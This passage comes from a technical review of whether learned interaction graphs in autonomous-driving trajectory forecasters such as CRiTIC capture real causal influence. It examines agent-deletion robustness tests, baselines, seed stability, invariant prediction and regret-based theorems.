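Since 87% of agents are non-causal on average, deleting all of them can turn a busy junction into a nearly empty one. Deletion tests on other kinds of models also produce unusual inputs. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), earlier work on a method called ROAR showed that a drop in performance after a deletion reflects both the importance of the missing information and how unusual the remaining input is. ROAR separates the two by retraining the model on the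 reduced inputs. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports a related trade-off in tests on images, where methods that remove information more effectively also make the images unlike the training data faster.

The matched deletion partly solves this problem by removing the same number of agents from each group. Forecasts changed by 0.145 metres without the causal agents and by 0.051 metres without an equal number of non-causal ones, so the models weren't reacting only to how empty the scene was. But causal agents are also much closer to the vehicle, and Roelofs and colleagues found that models generally reacted less to deletions further away. A model that gave more weight to nearby agents could produce the same gap without representing influence. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to match the deleted agents by distance as well as number, and preferably by speed and type.

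Makansi and colleagues avoid the need for labels by adding agents instead of deleting them. They take an agent from another scene, or from another time in the same scene, and insert it into the model's input. The inserted agent can't have affected the recorded driver, so it shouldn't improve the forecast. This method has its own drawback, because a car inserted directly in the driver's path should change the forecast.

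They also found that several models barely used other agents on common pedestrian and driving datasets, relying almost entirely on the target's own past. Such a model would do very well on the non-causal deletions, because removing agents it barely uses would hardly change its forecast. Low sensitivity to these deletions therefore means little unless the model still responds to causal agents. By one measure, Wayformer's forecasts changed less than any other model's when non-causal agents were deleted, but the same was true when causal agents were deleted.

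A method designed to filter out irrelevant agents can also make a model less sensitive to relevant ones. When Jost and colleagues added an information bottleneck to MTR, its sensitivity to the deletion of non-causal agents fell from 12.7% to 11.6%, and its sensitivity to the deletion of causal agents fell from 61.7% to 58.1%. Much of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore come from the model responding less to all agents.

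### A baseline that cannot see the deletion

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) built a more recent benchmark, *ControlledShifts*, from about 45,000 Waymo scenes. They counted the non-causal agents in each scene, held back the 15% of scenes with the most, and deleted those agents to make a test set. They trained the models on the remaining scenes, unaltered. They tested four forecasting models and a simple baseline that receives only the recording vehicle's own past, with no map or other agents. The baseline is a useful check on how much of the error comes from the choice of scenes.

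| Model | minADE on ordinary scenes (metres) | minADE on altered crowded scenes (metres) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.82 | 5.13 | 6% |
| AutoBot | 2.47 | 3.22 | 30% |
| Scene Transformer | 1.60 | 2.17 | 35% |
| Wayformer | 0.92 | 1.13 | 23% |
| MTR | 1.19 | 1.48 | 24% |

Deleting other agents can't affect the baseline, which never had any information about them. Its error still rose by 6%, so the vehicle's path must have been harder to predict in the held-back scenes. The baseline's error at the final point of the path rose by 12%, compared with 21–27% for the four models. When Navarro and colleagues instead split the scenes at random and deleted no agents, the errors on the two sets were almost the same.

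Subtracting the baseline's 6% to estimate the effect of the deletion gives an answer that depends on the units. In metres, the baseline's minADE rose by 0.31, more than Wayformer's (0.21) or MTR's (0.29). The crowded scenes may also have unusual road layouts, which could increase the error of a model that uses the map but not of a baseline without one. Testing each model on the same crowded scenes with all agents still present would help to separate these effects. Roelofs and colleagues made that comparison in the original benchmark, measuring every scene before and after the deletion.

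## What robustness shows about the learned graph

When Ahmadi and colleagues deleted the agents that human labellers had judged irrelevant, CRiTIC's forecasts changed much less than those of other models. They credit the graph for this, describing the model as more robust "thanks to its causal reasoning power". Written out in steps, the argument is:

- A model whose graph has the right arrows ignores agents that don't influence the target.
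- CRiTIC ignores such agents, because deleting them hardly changes its forecasts.
- Therefore, CRiTIC's graph has the right arrows.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Having no speeding fines doesn't show that someone drives carefully, because people who never drive have none either. Passing a deletion test is good evidence for a graph only if models with wrong graphs usually fail it.

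### A predictor that ignores everyone

A forecaster that uses only the target's own past passes the test perfectly, because deleting other agents can't change its forecasts. Yet its graph has no arrows, not even from a pedestrian to the car waiting at the crossing. Ahmadi and colleagues note that such a "socially ignorant" model would be 100% robust, which they call "not favorable", and they advise against discussing robustness without the edge share.

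Some of the forecasters that Makansi and colleagues tested came close to this extreme. On nuScenes, Trajectron++ had the same minADE, 0.49 metres, with and without the surrounding agents. On recordings of professional basketball, where players constantly react to each other, its error rose from 4.86 to 6.62 when they removed the other players. The design could therefore learn interactions, but doing so would have done little to improve its predictions on the driving data.

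Navarro and colleagues got a similar result in their crowded-scene test. They give each model a stability score, where 1 means its errors are about as low as with a random split of the data into training and test sets. The baseline with no map and no other agents scored 0.954, ahead of AutoBot, Scene Transformer and Wayformer, all of which forecast far more accurately. Only MTR scored higher, at 0.991. Navarro and colleagues therefore report a separate accuracy score, on which the baseline comes last.

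A model can also score well by ignoring most agents instead of all of them. In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner that brakes for real hazards but also, wrongly, for roadside mailboxes. They tested several filters that hide objects from the planner, and scored how stable the plan remained when they added one more irrelevant object. A filter that hid everything physically unable to affect the vehicle raised the stability score from 0.82 to 0.99, but it hid 67% of all objects, most of which had never affected the planner. Two other filters also improved stability, but they hid real hazards too, and the share of cases in which the planner responded correctly to a change in a hazard fell from 63–69% to 10–27%. Guo and colleagues conclude that a stability score should not be interpreted on its own.

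A made-up example shows how little a pass might be worth. Suppose 90% of models with a causal graph would pass a deletion test, and so would 80% of models whose graph is merely sparse, with few arrows but not necessarily the right ones. Someone who begins with a 50% belief that a model's graph is causal should, after a pass, raise it to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.53$$

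or 53%. If the model then also responds correctly when a lead car brakes, and only 30% of merely sparse graphs would manage that compared with 90% of causal ones, the belief rises to 77%, treating the two tests as independent. Nobody knows the real pass rates. The calculation only shows that what counts is the difference between them.

With the same numbers, failing the deletion test would lower the belief from 50% to 33%, a larger change than passing would produce. A failure still wouldn't prove the graph wrong. It would show that the model's forecast depends on the deleted agents, which could happen because the emptier scene is unfamiliar, because the model was using parked cars to locate the road, or because the labellers overlooked a real influence.

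In CRiTIC, the score for each arrow depends on every agent in the scene, so deleting a distant van could remove the arrow from a lead car to its follower, even if the original graph was entirely correct. This possibility also weakens the first premise.

### CRiTIC after the deletion

Ahmadi and colleagues compared CRiTIC with MTR at two settings of the edge share. In this experiment the models predicted only the recording vehicle's path:

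| Model | minADE with all agents (metres) | minADE without non-causal agents (metres) | Average absolute change (metres) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 | 0.360 | 0.073 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, edge share 20% | 0.362 | 0.380 | 0.058 | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, edge share 4% | 0.389 | 0.399 | 0.039 | 9.9% |

The paper's headline improvement in robustness, up to 54%, is the reduction from 21.5% to 9.9%. A small part of this reduction comes from dividing CRiTIC's change by its own original error, which is larger than MTR's. Dividing by MTR's error instead would give 11.4%, so most of the reduction would remain.

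MTR nevertheless stays more accurate after the deletion, with an error of 0.360 metres compared with 0.399 for the more robust version of CRiTIC. MTR's error after the deletion is also slightly lower than the error of either version of CRiTIC when every agent is present. A steadier forecast might still be worth some loss of accuracy, because a vehicle's sensors can lose distant cars from one moment to the next.

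The results were similar when the models were trained on a fifth of the data and also learned to predict other agents. The relative change was 19.5% for MTR, 15.4% for CRiTIC with an edge share of 20%, and 9.4% with an edge share of 4%. MTR was again the most accurate of the three before and after the deletion.

In both experiments, CRiTIC became more robust and less accurate as it kept fewer arrows. The 4% setting looks too strict if the aim is to match the labels, which mark 13% of agents as causal. With 32 surrounding agents, the labellers would mark about four, while an edge share of 4% leaves an average of 1.3 arrows pointing to each agent. If the recording vehicle receives the average number, its graph leaves out at least two-thirds of the causal agents. It may well receive more, since parked cars need none. Still, the most robust version of CRiTIC could score well partly because it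 lacks arrows it should have. A separate test that deletes the causal agents would help to settle this, but Ahmadi and colleagues report only the deletion of non-causal ones.

### Robustness with the gate switched off

Ahmadi and colleagues found that CRiTIC was still more robust than the other models they compared when its edge share was set to 100%, which lets all information through the gate. At least some of its robustness therefore doesn't depend on filtering agents when it makes a prediction.

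They suggest that training with the gate aligned the model's attention weights with the graph. This is plausible because any attention to an agent without an arrow brings in noise during training. But the noise may also have taught the model to rely less on surrounding agents in general. Roelofs and colleagues got a smaller improvement without any graph by randomly dropping surrounding agents while training MultiPath++. The relative change fell from 25.1% to 22.0%, although the ordinary error rose from 0.900 to 0.948 metres.

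Ahmadi and colleagues also trained versions of CRiTIC with parts removed. Without the discovery network, the relative change was 23.6%. Including the network reduced it to 15.7%, and adding the auxiliary task of reconstructing hidden parts of the past reduced it to 15.4%. So the network contributes to robustness. Without it, CRiTIC had a larger change than MTR's 19.5%, perhaps because CRiTIC keeps the map out of the attention layers where agents exchange information, which could make other agents more useful for locating the road.

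The reconstruction task improved the graph's agreement with human labels from 0.348 to 0.373, where 1 is perfect, but barely changed robustness. If robustness came mainly from having the right arrows, one might expect both measures to improve together, though both changes are small enough to be chance differences between training runs.

A useful control would be to train CRiTIC with a gate that keeps the same number of arrows but chooses them without learning. Studies of traffic forecasting at fixed road sensors, where each node of the graph is a sensor, suggest that some of the benefit of a graph can come from limiting the connections, whichever ones remain. In one set of one-hour forecasts from *Sparse Graph Learning from Spatiotemporal Time Series* (2022), the average error was 3.556 with the reference graph, 3.517 with a random graph and 3.740 with no links between sensors. *General Semantic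 Knowledge Infusion for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Forecasting* (2026) likewise reports that most of the models tested improved when a random graph replaced the one based on road distances.

A random graph would probably do much worse for individual road users, because it would often cut the link from the car directly ahead. A graph with an arrow from each of the nearest few agents would be a stronger control. If CRiTIC were no more robust or accurate than a model using that graph, little of its performance could be credited to the graph it learned.

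### Agreement with human labels

Ahmadi and colleagues also compared the arrows with the human labels, which CRiTIC never receives in training. This comparison is closer to a test of the graph itself. They measured precision, the share of the graph's arrows that come from agents labelled causal, and recall, the share of agents labelled causal that have an arrow. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision–recall curve summarizes performance across all thresholds, and is 0.373 for the full model.

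If 13% of agents are causal, a random ranking would score about 0.13, so CRiTIC does nearly three times as well as chance. Its score is still far from perfect, since averaged over recall levels, only about 37% of the agents that the graph picks out are ones that the labellers marked.

But chance is an easy standard to beat. Causal agents are on average much closer to the recording vehicle than other agents are, so ranking agents by distance alone should also score well above 0.13. Ahmadi and colleagues don't report a result for such a ranking, so it is unclear how much CRiTIC has learned about influence beyond the fact that nearby agents matter more.

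The comparison is also unfair to CRiTIC because the labels cover 20 seconds of driving, while CRiTIC infers its graph from 1.1 seconds. A cyclist who gets in the vehicle's way ten seconds later has a causal label, but an arrow from that cyclist would be wrong for the earlier moment. Even a perfect graph of each short scene would therefore score below 1. Because the labels concern only the recording vehicle, nobody has checked the arrows between other road users.

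### Forecasts in unfamiliar places

A model that has learned real influences might be expected to cope better in a new place, where accidental patterns from its training data no longer hold. Ahmadi and colleagues tested this on INTERACTION, training on some kinds of road and testing on others in different locations:

| Model | Average error, training domain (metres) | Average error, new domain (metres) | Gap | Final-point error, training domain (metres) | Final-point error, new domain (metres) | Gap |
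|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| CRiTIC | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 1.07 | 0.56 |

The CRiTIC paper describes the smaller gap in average error between familiar and unfamiliar roads as an improvement of up to 29%. The gap shrank by 0.08 metres, of which 0.05 came from CRiTIC doing worse on familiar roads and 0.03 from it doing better on unfamiliar ones. At the final point of the path, the two models were equally accurate on unfamiliar roads, and CRiTIC's gap was smaller only because its error on familiar roads was larger. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a model is accurate, because a model with equally large errors everywhere would have no gap.

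The improvement of 0.03 metres on unfamiliar roads is more relevant. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that some of the difference between places comes from agents that don't influence the target, which CRiTIC uses less. They present this as a hypothesis. They couldn't test it by checking which agents the model used, because the causal labels cover only Waymo scenes. A bottleneck can also improve performance in new places by making it harder for a model to memorise its training data.

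### The best case for a causal reading

CRiTIC's predictions use information about at least some other agents. On Waymo's standard test, which covers many target agents, its minADE was 0.603 metres, compared with 0.605 for MTR, and its other scores were also close to MTR's. The arrows in its graph agree with human labels much better than chance, although it wasn't trained on those labels. General insensitivity to other agents could explain the deletion results, but not this agreement. The simplest explanation for both is that the graph identifies many of the agents that matter.

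Many of those agents are probably real influences. A driver must respond to the car directly ahead, and that car is also one of the most useful for forecasting. If most predictive links in ordinary traffic are of this kind, a limited number of arrows will often go to causes, as Ahmadi and colleagues expect. They argue that MTR's small advantage in accuracy comes from overfitting to accidental patterns, which the deletion disrupts. That could explain part of the advantage, but MTR keeps most of it after the deletion.

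The deletion test can also detect errors that predictive accuracy does not reveal. In the roadworks example, training would reward a false arrow from car X to car Y, because both drivers respond to the same unrecorded worker. If Y were the recording vehicle and the labellers correctly judged X irrelevant, deleting X would change the forecast and expose the arrow. Because the test relies on human judgements of relevance instead of forecasting accuracy, passing it is at least some evidence against false arrows of this kind.

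How much the robustness test shows about the learned graph depends on the labellers, who might themselves mistake two cars slowing together for one reacting to the other. The labels also concern only an agent's presence, so the test doesn't show how Y would respond if X drove differently. Some theorems derive causal knowledge from robustness, but they assume that a model is robust to far more varied changes than deleting bystanders.

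### Retraining with different random seeds

If a model has learned who influences whom, another copy trained on the same data should learn much the same influences. Training uses random starting parameters and a random order of examples, both controlled by a number called a seed. Jost and colleagues trained five copies of QEANet that differed only in their seeds. Their agreement on which agents helped was about what chance would produce.

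They measured each agent's help with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. With $N$ as the set of surrounding agents and $v(S)$ as the model's error when it receives only the agents in $S$, agent $i$'s value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the same as adding the agents one at a time in a random order and averaging the change in error when $i$ joins. A negative value means that adding $i$ reduces the error on average.

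In the first queue of three cars, where C follows B and B follows A, the error variance in predicting C was 1.5 using only C's past, 0.5 with A added, and 0.25 with B added, whether or not A was included. Adding A first lowers the error variance by 1, but adding it after B doesn't lower it at all. A's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.5, and B's is −0.75. A gets a large share of the credit for the reduction, although the multivariate Granger graph has no arrow from A to C. In the roadworks example, car X has a Shapley value of −0.8 although it doesn't influence Y.

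Shapley values measure how much an agent improves a model's accuracy, not how much it influences other agents on the road. Makansi and colleagues, who introduced this use of Shapley values, say that a helpful agent can be interpreted as a causal influence only if there are no hidden common causes and no effects within a single time step. Even then, a value near zero could mean that the model failed to learn a real influence. Jost and colleagues call agents that make forecasts worse "confounding agents", but these are not confounders in the causal sense of hidden common causes.

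For each agent, Jost and colleagues counted how many of the five copies it helped. If each agent had a 50% chance of helping each copy, the result would be the same across all five copies for only one agent in sixteen, and the observed pattern was close to this. They also ran one trained copy five times with different random draws during prediction, and the results were highly consistent. The disagreement between copies therefore comes from training rather than from measurement noise.

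The count may exaggerate the problem, because it uses only the sign of each value. A car parked 80 metres away might improve one copy's forecast and worsen another's, both by negligible amounts. If a scene has one important agent and thirty like the parked car, the copies could agree completely about the important one and their overall agreement could still look almost random. But the copies also disagree about important agents. In MTR, the agents that humans had labelled causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast.

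None of the models that Jost and colleagues tested learns an explicit graph, so their results don't show that CRiTIC's arrows would change from one training run to the next. CRiTIC's penalty on arrows might make the graph more stable by removing weak links, or less stable if several agents carry similar information and training picks one arbitrarily. Comparing graphs from several runs would show whether the arrows change, but Ahmadi and colleagues don't report doing so.

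Zügner, Aubet and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Joint Graph Inference and Forecasting*, made this comparison for four other models that learn graphs, including the neural relational inference network of Kipf and colleagues. They trained each model five times and calculated how strongly the scores for possible links correlated between runs and with a reference graph. Some of their results were:

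| Model | Data | Correlation between runs | Correlation with reference graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural relational inference | Simulated diffusion | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Neural relational inference | Simulated one-way influences | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GDN | Los Angeles road sensors | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| GTS | Los Angeles road sensors | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| MTGNN | Los Angeles road sensors | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Zügner and colleagues knew the true graph in the two simulations because they had built it into the data. Neural relational inference learned much the same graph each time, but it was unrelated to the true one, which shows that a graph can be repeatable and wrong. These simulations were a hard case for the method because they had 100 series and a fixed graph, whereas the method infers a new graph for every short window and suits smaller systems. In a system of five particles, it recovered nearly all the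 springs between them.

The reference graph for the Los Angeles data comes from distances along the road network, so it isn't a verified causal graph. GTS produced the most accurate forecasts on those data, although its graph was almost unrelated to the road network.

Every copy trains on the same recordings with the same objective, so they can all learn the same misleading pattern. With enough data from the roadworks example, each one should learn the false arrow from X to Y. Agreement between runs can rule out arrows that depend on chance differences between training runs, but it can't rule out a hidden common cause.

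Researchers in other fields already report this kind of check. *Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data* (2026) describes graphs of influences on democratisation learned with five different seeds. Out of 396 possible arrows, 49 appeared in all five graphs and 92 in at least one. The graph in the main text had 84 arrows, so 35 were missing from at least one other run. *Interpretable deep convolutional model for nonlinear multivariate time series in complex systems* (2025) plots a link only if its average strength across runs is more than 1.95 times its standard deviation. Researchers could similarly report which links in a driving model's graph are stable across runs for each scene.

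### A bottleneck without a graph

Jost and colleagues also tested whether limiting information could make forecasting models more selective. They added a module that compresses the data on surrounding agents, taking the target's own motion into account, and penalised the model for the amount of information it let through. CRiTIC relies on a similar principle, but this module has no arrows. The table gives the average absolute change in minADE, relative to the original error, when they deleted each group of agents:

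| Model | Causal agents deleted | Non-causal agents deleted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% | 12.7% | 4.9 |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% | 11.6% | 5.0 |
| EDA | 72.7% | 17.0% | 4.3 |
| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% | 14.8% | 4.4 |

In both models, sensitivity to relevant and irrelevant agents fell by similar proportions, so the ratios hardly changed. For MTR, the changes were also small compared with the variation between training runs.

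Accuracy on the Waymo data improved slightly, with minADE falling from 0.673 to 0.664 metres for MTR and from 0.654 to 0.640 for EDA. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models made better use of other agents. On nuScenes, the bottleneck reduced QEANet's error by 0.011 metres when the input included the surrounding agents and by 0.007 metres when it didn't. Much of the benefit therefore did not come from choosing the right agents.

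In one sign of better selection, the average Shapley value of the causal agents that helped all five copies of MTR went from about −0.5 to about −3, meaning these agents helped considerably more. But the number of helpful causal agents did not increase, and the copies still disagreed about as much as before. Jost and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck does not improve a model's ability to distinguish causal from non-causal agents.

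CRiTIC reduced sensitivity to non-causal agents by far more than this bottleneck did, and its explicit graph may make it more selective. The two papers' percentages aren't directly comparable, because Jost and colleagues measured 12.7% for MTR, while Ahmadi and colleagues measured 19.5% and 21.5%. A fair comparison would require deleting the causal agents from the inputs to CRiTIC and MTR under the same conditions. If CRiTIC's sensitivity to that deletion were also about half of MTR's, its robustness would seem to come from using other agents less in general. If its sensitivity stayed close to MTR's, there would be much better reason to think the graph had learned which agents matter.

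## What varied conditions and interventions can add

The theorems that derive causal knowledge from robustness build on the idea that a causal relation still holds when conditions change. A driver who brakes for the car ahead will probably do so in any town, but a coincidental pattern in one town's traffic may not appear in the next.

### Relations that hold in every environment

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a method. It needs data from several environments, such as different towns, along with a target variable Y and a list of possible causes. For each subset $S$ of the possible causes, the analyst tests whether Y depends on $S$ in the same way everywhere. In the linear version, this means that

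$$Y^e = X^e_S\,\gamma + \varepsilon^e$$

holds in every environment $e$ with the same weights $\gamma$ and the same distribution of the error $\varepsilon$, which must be independent of $X_S$. The method returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

Suppose cars W and Y both respond to car X, W after one step and Y after two. With accelerations measured relative to their averages,

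$$W_t = X_{t-1} + \varepsilon^W_t, \qquad Y_t = 0.5\,X_{t-2} + \varepsilon^Y_t$$

The noise has variance 1 for W and 0.25 for Y. X's acceleration varies independently from step to step, with variance 1 in town A and 4 in town B, where traffic keeps stopping and starting. An analyst forecasts $Y_t$ from $X_{t-2}$, from $W_{t-1}$, from both or from neither:

| Predictors | Weights in A | Weights in B | Error variance in A | Error variance in B | Same in both? |
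|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.50 | 1.25 | No |
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| W | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.45 | No |
| X and W | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

Only X appears in both subsets that pass, so the method returns X. A multivariate Granger analysis of either town would have found the same arrow. The second town becomes useful if nobody recorded X. As at the roadworks, a Granger analysis of one town would then produce a false arrow, here from W to Y. With both towns, W's weight changes from 0.25 to 0.4, so no subset passes. This warns the analyst that something is missing.

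If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% probability that every variable the method returns is a true cause. Peters and colleagues prove this without assuming faithfulness, and the analyst doesn't need to know what differs between the environments. However, the method may return nothing, and with only one environment it always should, because the empty subset passes trivially. An analyst can divide a single town's recordings into environments, for instance by time of day, but not by anything that Y's behaviour affects, such as whether there was a near miss.

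One of the two assumptions that matter most for traffic is that Y responds to its causes in the same way in every environment. If drivers in town B follow more closely, X's weight might be 0.7 there instead of 0.5, and X would fail the test even though it is a true cause. According to Peters and colleagues, violations of this kind usually make the method miss causes rather than report false ones.

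The other assumption is that no hidden variable affects both Y and its causes. In the roadworks example, an unrecorded worker's signals affect car X after one step and car Y after two. Suppose X's driver copies the signals exactly, and their variance is 1 in town A and 4 in town B. The weight of X in forecasting Y is then 1 in both towns, with an error variance of 0.25. Y's variance is 1.25 in town A and 4.25 in town B, so the empty subset fails and the method returns X, which has no effect on Y. If X's driver followed the signals only roughly, with the noise variance of 0.25 used earlier, X's weight would be 0.8 in town A and 0.94 in town B, so X would fail too. Peters and colleagues extend the method to hidden causes, but the extension doesn't cover this example because it requires that the difference between environments not act on those causes.

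The method also needs the same variables in every environment, but every Waymo scene has new agents. Researchers would have to define roles, such as "the car ahead" or "the nearest pedestrian", and the result would be a rule about those roles instead of a graph of one scene. Testing every subset of 32 possible causes is as impractical as testing every combination of removals, but assuming at most three true causes would leave only 5,489 subsets to test.

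Measuring a forecaster's accuracy in a new place is a much weaker test than checking whether each relation stayed the same. Even on this weaker test, CRiTIC's average error roughly doubled on unfamiliar roads.

### When low regret requires a causal model

Peters and colleagues look for relations that stay the same across conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, start instead with a decision-maker that copes well with change and prove that it must have learned a causal model. By "agents" they mean decision-makers, not road users, and a forecasting program could be one.

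The decision-maker chooses an action and receives a utility that depends on the action and the state of the world. Its regret $\delta$ is the gap between the expected utility of its policy $\pi$ and that of the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

The changes it has to cope with are local interventions. Each one sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms it without reference to other variables, for example by making car A brake or by adding 2 metres per second to its speed. A mixture applies one of several such interventions at random, with known probabilities. If the regret is at most $\delta$ after every mixture of local interventions, then its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model $P'$ with

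$$\lvert P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)\rvert \le \gamma(\delta)$$

Here $v_i$ is the value of a variable and $pa_i$ are the values of its direct causes. The error bound $\gamma$ is zero when there is no regret and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The model covers everything that directly or indirectly affects the utility.

The proof works by finding the point at which the decision-maker changes its mind. Suppose a perfect forecaster has to predict whether car B will brake, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can't see the scene, but it knows which mixture of interventions the experimenter has chosen. The experimenter wants to know

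$$p = \Pr(B \text{ brakes} \mid do(A \text{ brakes}))$$

The experimenter always makes A brake, then leaves B alone with probability $q$ and otherwise prevents B from braking. If $p$ is the probability that B brakes when left alone, B brakes with overall probability $qp$, so the forecaster should switch from predicting "no braking" to "braking" when $qp$ passes one half. If it switches at $q = 0.714$, then $p = 0.5/0.714 \approx 0.7$.

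The experimenter repeats this with A held at a steady speed. If B brakes with a probability of only 0.1, A's braking must affect B's. (When $p$ is below one half, the alternative intervention has to force B to brake, and the switch comes at $q = 0.5/(1-p)$, which is 0.556 here.) In the debris example, where neither car affects the other, the experimenter would find a probability of 0.1 both times. The full proof starts from the variables that directly affect the utility and works back through their causes, holding all but one variable fixed to find which of the others that one depends on.

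A forecaster with some regret may switch too early or too late. With regret of up to 0.1, it might switch anywhere between $q = 0.643$ and $q = 0.786$, so the estimate of $p$ could range from 0.64 to 0.78. A range this wide can make weak influences undetectable.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The decision doesn't affect the state of the world on which the utility depends. This fits a roadside camera that forecasts traffic, but not a vehicle choosing a path among other drivers.
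- No single policy is best however the world behaves.
- Regret stays low after all mixtures of local interventions on all the relevant variables, including those that the decision-maker can't observe.
- The decision-maker knows which intervention has taken place. One that copes without this knowledge also satisfies the theorem, since it could simply ignore the information.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function and the set of variables, each of which has finitely many values.

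The theorem also holds only for "almost all" tasks, excluding finely balanced ones where a variable affects the outcome but never the expected utility.

### Deleted agents and new cities as shifts

Richens and Everitt count hiding part of the input as a local intervention, so the deletion tests fall within the required set. But hiding inputs would not be enough by itself. Suppose B brakes whenever A does, either because B's driver copies A or because both respond to debris. The recordings and the best forecast would be the same in both cases, whichever agents the experimenter hid, unless someone changed what A does.

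Actually keeping an agent off the road is a different kind of shift. If "absent" is one of the values an agent's variable can take, setting it to "absent" is a local intervention, and the other road users can respond. The theorem doesn't cover changes to the set of variables, such as adding a lane of cars that the model has no variables for.

Road users behave differently in a new city, but road layout, speeds and driving habits all change together. A handful of cities therefore gives only a few combined shifts, while the theorem requires separate changes to every variable and all mixtures of those changes. A small error in a new city also does not establish low regret, because regret depends on the best possible forecast there, which nobody knows.

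Even a forecaster that met every condition might output a wrong graph. The theorem guarantees that a causal model can be recovered from the forecaster's decisions across all the shifts, but not that this model matches the graph produced by a particular part of the network, such as CRiTIC's discovery network. To apply the theorem to CRiTIC, researchers would have to study how its forecasts change under interventions, and could ignore its graph.

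Later work relaxes some of the conditions. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the world, which is closer to a vehicle's situation, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026). That paper studies decision-makers that have to infer from their own experience what has changed. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) limits average regret instead of worst-case regret, and recovers the effects of the decision-maker's own actions but not counterfactuals, such as whether a particular driver who braked would have braked anyway.

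Competence in a single environment supports weaker conclusions about what an agent has learned. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent able to reach many different goals in one environment must have learned how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Those probabilities do not always determine the causal relations between variables. A planner that drives well all over one city may therefore have learned what tends to follow each of its own manoeuvres, but not whether two other cars influence each other.

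### Giving the hidden cause a place in the model

Driving data will always leave out some common causes, so another approach is to add a hidden variable to the model and estimate it. Löwe and colleagues tried this with their simulated particles, some of which pull others by springs. They extended the encoder to estimate both the hidden variable and the graph, then passed both to the decoder.

In one experiment by Löwe and colleagues, the hidden variable was a temperature that made all the forces in a recording weaker or stronger. A rough equivalent in traffic would be rain that makes every driver respond more cautiously. The temperature took one of three equally likely values, and in one setting the model identified the correct value 64% of the time. It recovered the graph better than both a model that assumed the average temperature and a model that left temperature out. However, the researchers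 had given its decoder the true laws of motion, which nobody could supply for drivers.

In a second experiment, they hid one of the particles. Models that ignored it or replaced it with an average produced worse graphs as the number of particles it influenced increased. The model that estimated the hidden particle's path stayed closer to the results with full data. It underestimated how much that particle moved but still improved the forecasts for the visible ones. Training it on the hidden particle's true path helped only slightly more.

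This is encouraging for a case such as a car hidden behind a lorry, because a hidden car follows much the same rules as a visible one, whereas a road worker's signal or a patch of debris does not. The experimenters also knew what kind of variable was missing and built the model to match. They acknowledge that the method may not identify the hidden cause, and that the Granger arrows may still differ from the causal ones. In the roadworks example, a model could explain the data equally well with a hidden signal or with an arrow from X to Y, and accurate forecasts wouldn't show which is right.

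### Using differences between environments

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity*, look for further evidence in how relations change between environments. Their example is the sales of two products in several regions. Unrecorded consumer sentiment affects both products, so the sales of one help to predict the sales of the other. If sentiment works the same way in every region, this misleading relation is as stable as a causal one, and data from more regions wouldn't help to tell the two apart. But a promotion in one region might change how one product's sales affect the other's there, while leaving the influence of sentiment unchanged.

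For a possible arrow between two series, let $a_k$ be the weight that an analyst would estimate in environment $k$. In the linear case,

$$a_k = w + c + \Delta_k$$

where $w$ is the true causal weight, $c$ is the contribution of the hidden cause, and $\Delta_k$ is the change caused by an intervention in that environment. Since $w$ and $c$ are both constant, invariance can't separate them. The method, called GRACE in a later version of the paper, therefore looks for the changes. It fits one weight shared by all environments plus a small number of deviations, without knowing in advance where the interventions took place. It also estimates hidden variables, somewhat as Löwe and colleagues do. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Flexible Time-windowed Granger Causality Integrating Heterogeneous Interventional Time Series Data*, had already used shared weights and deviations, but without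 modelling hidden common causes.

In a hypothetical set of recordings from five towns, the weight from a lead car to its follower is 0.5 in four towns and 0.2 in the fifth, where a safety campaign has persuaded drivers to keep a longer gap. The weight from car X to car Y at the roadworks is 0.8 in all five. Under GRACE, the change in the first weight would count as evidence of a causal arrow, but there would be no such evidence for the arrow from X to Y.

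Zhang and colleagues prove that the method finds the right environments if the intervention affects at least one of them but fewer than half, and if the change is large enough:

$$\lvert\Delta_k\rvert > \frac{N}{N-q}\,\lambda$$

$N$ is the number of environments, $q$ is the number in which the intervention acts on the arrow, and $\lambda$ is a threshold that suppresses small differences. With five towns, one intervention and $\lambda = 0.1$, the change must exceed 0.125, and in the example it is 0.3.

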